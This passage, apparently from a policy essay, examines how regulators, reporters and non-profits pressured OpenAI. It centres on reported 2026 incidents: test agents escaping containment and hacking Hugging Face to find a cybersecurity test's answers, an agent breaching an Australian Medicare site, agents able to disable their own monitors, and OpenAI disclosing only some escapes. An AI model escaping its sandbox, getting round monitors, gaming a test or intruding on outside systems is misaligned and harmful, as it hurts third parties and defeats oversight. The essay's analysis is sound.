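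The officials very probably caused OpenAI to keep the charity in control. OpenAI had announced the opposite plan, changed it while it still needed them not to object, and named them in its explanation. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the charity's assets, which may have made OpenAI more cautious. The campaigners' influence is harder to judge, because Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, so it had started long before the open letter.

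As part of OpenAI's litigation with Musk, its lawyers subpoenaed several non-profits that had pressed the company, and asked some of them about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Some of them called the subpoenas intimidation.

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico, describes the agreement as binding and mentions the committee that reviews each model's safety and security. The committee did not prevent the July 2026 break-in. Its clearest power is to stop a release, and the models responsible had not been released.

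### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents running on these models escaped from a test environment that should have kept them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

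OpenAI made the attack public on 21 July. Reuters covered the announcement in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) and later reported facts that OpenAI had not disclosed. The table shows what each side did next.

| Date in 2026 | Outsiders | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 21–25 July | Reuters reports that OpenAI took a week to notice the escape | Announces the attack |
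| 26 August | | Publishes a report and describes new safeguards |
| Early September | Reuters reveals another incident; California opens an investigation | Responds to the Reuters story |
| 25 September | | Announces a pause in training its most capable models |
| 29–30 September | A law group sues; California serves a subpoena | |
| 1 October | | Ends the pause; says it has alerted more than 100 organisations |
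| 16 November | California sues | Says the suit singles it out |

*'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the new safeguards included better-isolated test environments, less internet access and more monitoring of what models write as they reason. OpenAI described them before California announced an investigation, so neither the subpoena nor the lawsuit can have prompted them. The embarrassment of the break-in is enough to explain them, though OpenAI may also have expected legal trouble. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

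The pause doesn't show that the subpoena worked either. OpenAI announced it five days before the subpoena and ended it a day after, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

### California's lawsuit

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The company had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, which the state calls misleading. The second is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community shares. Lawyers have traditionally brought this claim over problems like polluted rivers and blocked roads.

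The complaint's title page cites only these two older laws, not SB 53. But according to Headwaters Wire, the state also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for. A company's promises can therefore matter in court even if the new AI law does not cover the incident.

The main question in the case is whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from models while it experiments on them, knew that these models could behave deceptively, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI could reasonably answer the first point by saying that a test of hacking ability reveals little if the model refuses to hack. That would justify removing the refusals, but it would also make it more important to isolate the test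 securely.

California asks the court for several things:

- an injunction, which is a court order to stop the unlawful practices
- an order to abate (end) the nuisance
- a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of any profits it made from the violations

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The complaint that OpenAI was singled out is fair if other companies took the same risks and the state ignored them. But it does little to show that OpenAI could not have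 foreseen the problem, since by his account every major lab had identified it.

Other outsiders have tried to press several developers at once. Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Duball also mentions a federal investigation of several developers in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

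Bonta's case rests partly on OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that it cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could disable the systems monitoring them, as well as OpenAI's research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that sees its candid reports quoted against it may publish fewer of them. The state can reduce this risk by asking for heavier penalties for incidents that a company concealed than for ones it reported promptly.

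### What a subpoena and a newspaper can discover

OpenAI told investigators that agents had slipped out of its control during tests more than 80 times, by Xinhua's account of the complaint, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. Anyone relying on the company's public statements would therefore have missed about two-thirds of them. The total is a poor measure of severity, because one incident might be an agent editing a website and another an attack lasting days.

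Reporters had found some incidents one at a time. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. The company responded after the report (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Reuters also reported how long an agent had been loose before OpenAI noticed (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*). California later included the wiki incident in its complaint against OpenAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

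The four non-profits had no subpoena and drew the incidents they list from news reports about a university library in New Mexico, an Australian health database, a false tip to the police in Philadelphia and vote counts in Georgia. Two of these incidents involved Anthropic's models, so reporters had covered more companies than California's lawsuit does.

A reporter can hear from victims, former staff and anyone else who noticed something odd, and can publish within days. But a reporter would struggle to count incidents that only the company knows about. An investigator can ask the company for the count, and a false answer carries legal risk.

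An investigator may still get much less than they ask for. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the California Attorney General's subpoena of OpenAI. According to the complaint the state later filed, OpenAI sent back public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident. The subpoena had largely failed to get the company's records, and Bonta sued 47 days after serving it. If the case survives OpenAI's attempts to have it dismissed, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can settle disputes. The complaint gives only the state's account, and a court may find that OpenAI provided more than the complaint suggests.

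Reporting and official investigation each work better with the other. A newspaper story gives an investigator a date and a victim to ask about, and a developer will find it harder to answer a specific question with a blog post. The enforcement lawyer who has read the story about Firm A can demand to know when one test was run and when staff first used the model. Without the story, she might have asked for "all documents concerning safety" and spent months arguing about what that meant.

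### The Medicare breach in Australia

An OpenAI agent also broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The most detailed account comes from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November 2026, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The agent had been asked to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get into another health agency's data, it got into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, about the incident on 10 September. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or personal information.

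OpenAI sent the message to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. The whole delay was therefore about 92 days:

| Stage | Days | Share of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 | 59% |
| Internal record to the email | 29 | 32% |
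| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 | 10% |

OpenAI may have recorded the incident before 12 August, in which case it kept the news to itself for longer. The delay in detecting the breach reflects poor monitoring. The delay in reporting it is harder to excuse, since the company already knew about the breach and needed only to send an email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said publicly that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He also complained to Altman directly and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). Three other government systems may have been affected. The government set up a taskforce, ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law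 it plans to introduce in 2027.

Australia's leverage was mostly public exposure, backed by the prospect of that law. It is hard to identify anything OpenAI did differently as a result. The company sent its notice two weeks before the rebuke. A few days after the rebuke, it disclosed contacts with US government websites, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). By 1 October it had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). But the review that found the Medicare breach was under way by August, so most of these notices would probably have gone out anyway, though the rebuke may have made them faster or more candid.

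Officials had their own reasons for delay. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The public learned this only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the state catches and fines the company, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

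If Firm A saves $300,000 by skipping its test, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million deters it only if the chance of getting caught is above 30%. The state can't see inside the company, so without a leak the chance may be closer to 5%, which makes the expected fine $50,000. If skipping the test also brings a launch forward and adds $5 billion to Firm A's value, the maximum fine is 0.02% of the gain and wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain.

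California seeks $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The state has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, so a violation by both would cost $5,000. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint says that the agents took about 17,600 separate actions in the Hugging Face attack, and counting each of these would give $88 million. The state could also count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

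Other states set higher fines. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation in a separate suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That is four times as much, but it still does little to offset a gain in the billions.

Making a company surrender its profits works better because the penalty grows with the gain. The condition becomes

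*p* × (*F* + *G*) > *G*

Suppose the chance of getting caught is 25%. The expected fine for skipping the $300,000 test is then $250,000, which is less than Firm A saves. If Firm A also has to give up the $300,000, the expected loss rises to $325,000, which is enough to deter it. If the gain is $5 billion, having to give it up raises the expected loss from $250,000 to about $1.25 billion. That is still less than the gain, because the company has a 75% chance of keeping everything. It would also be hard to prove how much of Firm A's profit came from skipping one test.

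A court order can do more than either. Suppose a judge forbids Firm A to let staff use its next model until an independent monitor confirms that the tests have run, and the delayed launch costs the firm $100 million. Even with a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $5 million, far more than the $300,000 saved. Once the order is in place, the monitor would almost certainly notice another missed test, and a judge can impose daily fines on a company that disobeys. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, which may be one reason California used an older law that also allows court orders.

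Such orders have drawbacks. Judges know little about testing AI models, and a vague order to use "adequate safeguards" would leave both sides arguing about its meaning. A long delay might also send Firm A's customers to a less careful rival. An order to run the tests the company had already promised avoids most of these problems.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who acted, and how | What changed at OpenAI | Would it have changed anyway? |
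|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements | A reporter, with leaked documents | Former staff kept their equity and could speak | For future leavers, probably; for past ones, probably not |
| Computing power for safety | A reporter and five senators, with questions | Looser wording of the promise | Nothing of substance changed |
| Restructuring | Two attorneys general who could block it; campaigners | The charity kept control, with safety conditions | Very unlikely |
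| Hugging Face | Reporters, private groups and California, with stories and lawsuits | New safeguards; more disclosure | Safeguards, probably; disclosure, partly |
| Medicare | Australia's government, with a public rebuke | Nothing that can be clearly traced to it | The notice had already arrived |

Officials had most influence over OpenAI when it needed something from them. The company could not safely restructure while the attorneys general objected, so they did not have to discover a secret or win a case. Bonta had far less influence a year later, when he wanted records and OpenAI wanted nothing from him. Officials therefore have reason to ask for safety conditions whenever a developer needs an approval or a contract, provided that the conditions are lawful and relevant. Such pressure doesn't always work. Anthropic refused the defence department's terms even though it risked losing its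 government business.

Reporters had the most success when the remedy was easy for the company to carry out and for others to check. This matches the evidence from other industries, but the exit agreements are only one case, and OpenAI is the only company in the table. Another developer might have fought the leaked documents in court or ignored them.

The public record also overrepresents successes. An official who wins conditions announces them, while one whose letter goes unanswered may never mention it, and a reporter who can't confirm a tip usually has no story. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders press developers 100 times and succeed 10 times. If every success becomes public but only one failure in ten does, the record will show 10 successes and 9 failures, which suggests a success rate of just over half when the true rate is one in ten.

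The record also leaves out some successes. If Firm A runs its test as soon as the reporter calls for comment, the editor may decide there is no longer much of a story. Reporters can make the record more accurate by publishing the questions a company refused to answer, and officials can do so by listing the requests it did not meet, as California did in its complaint.
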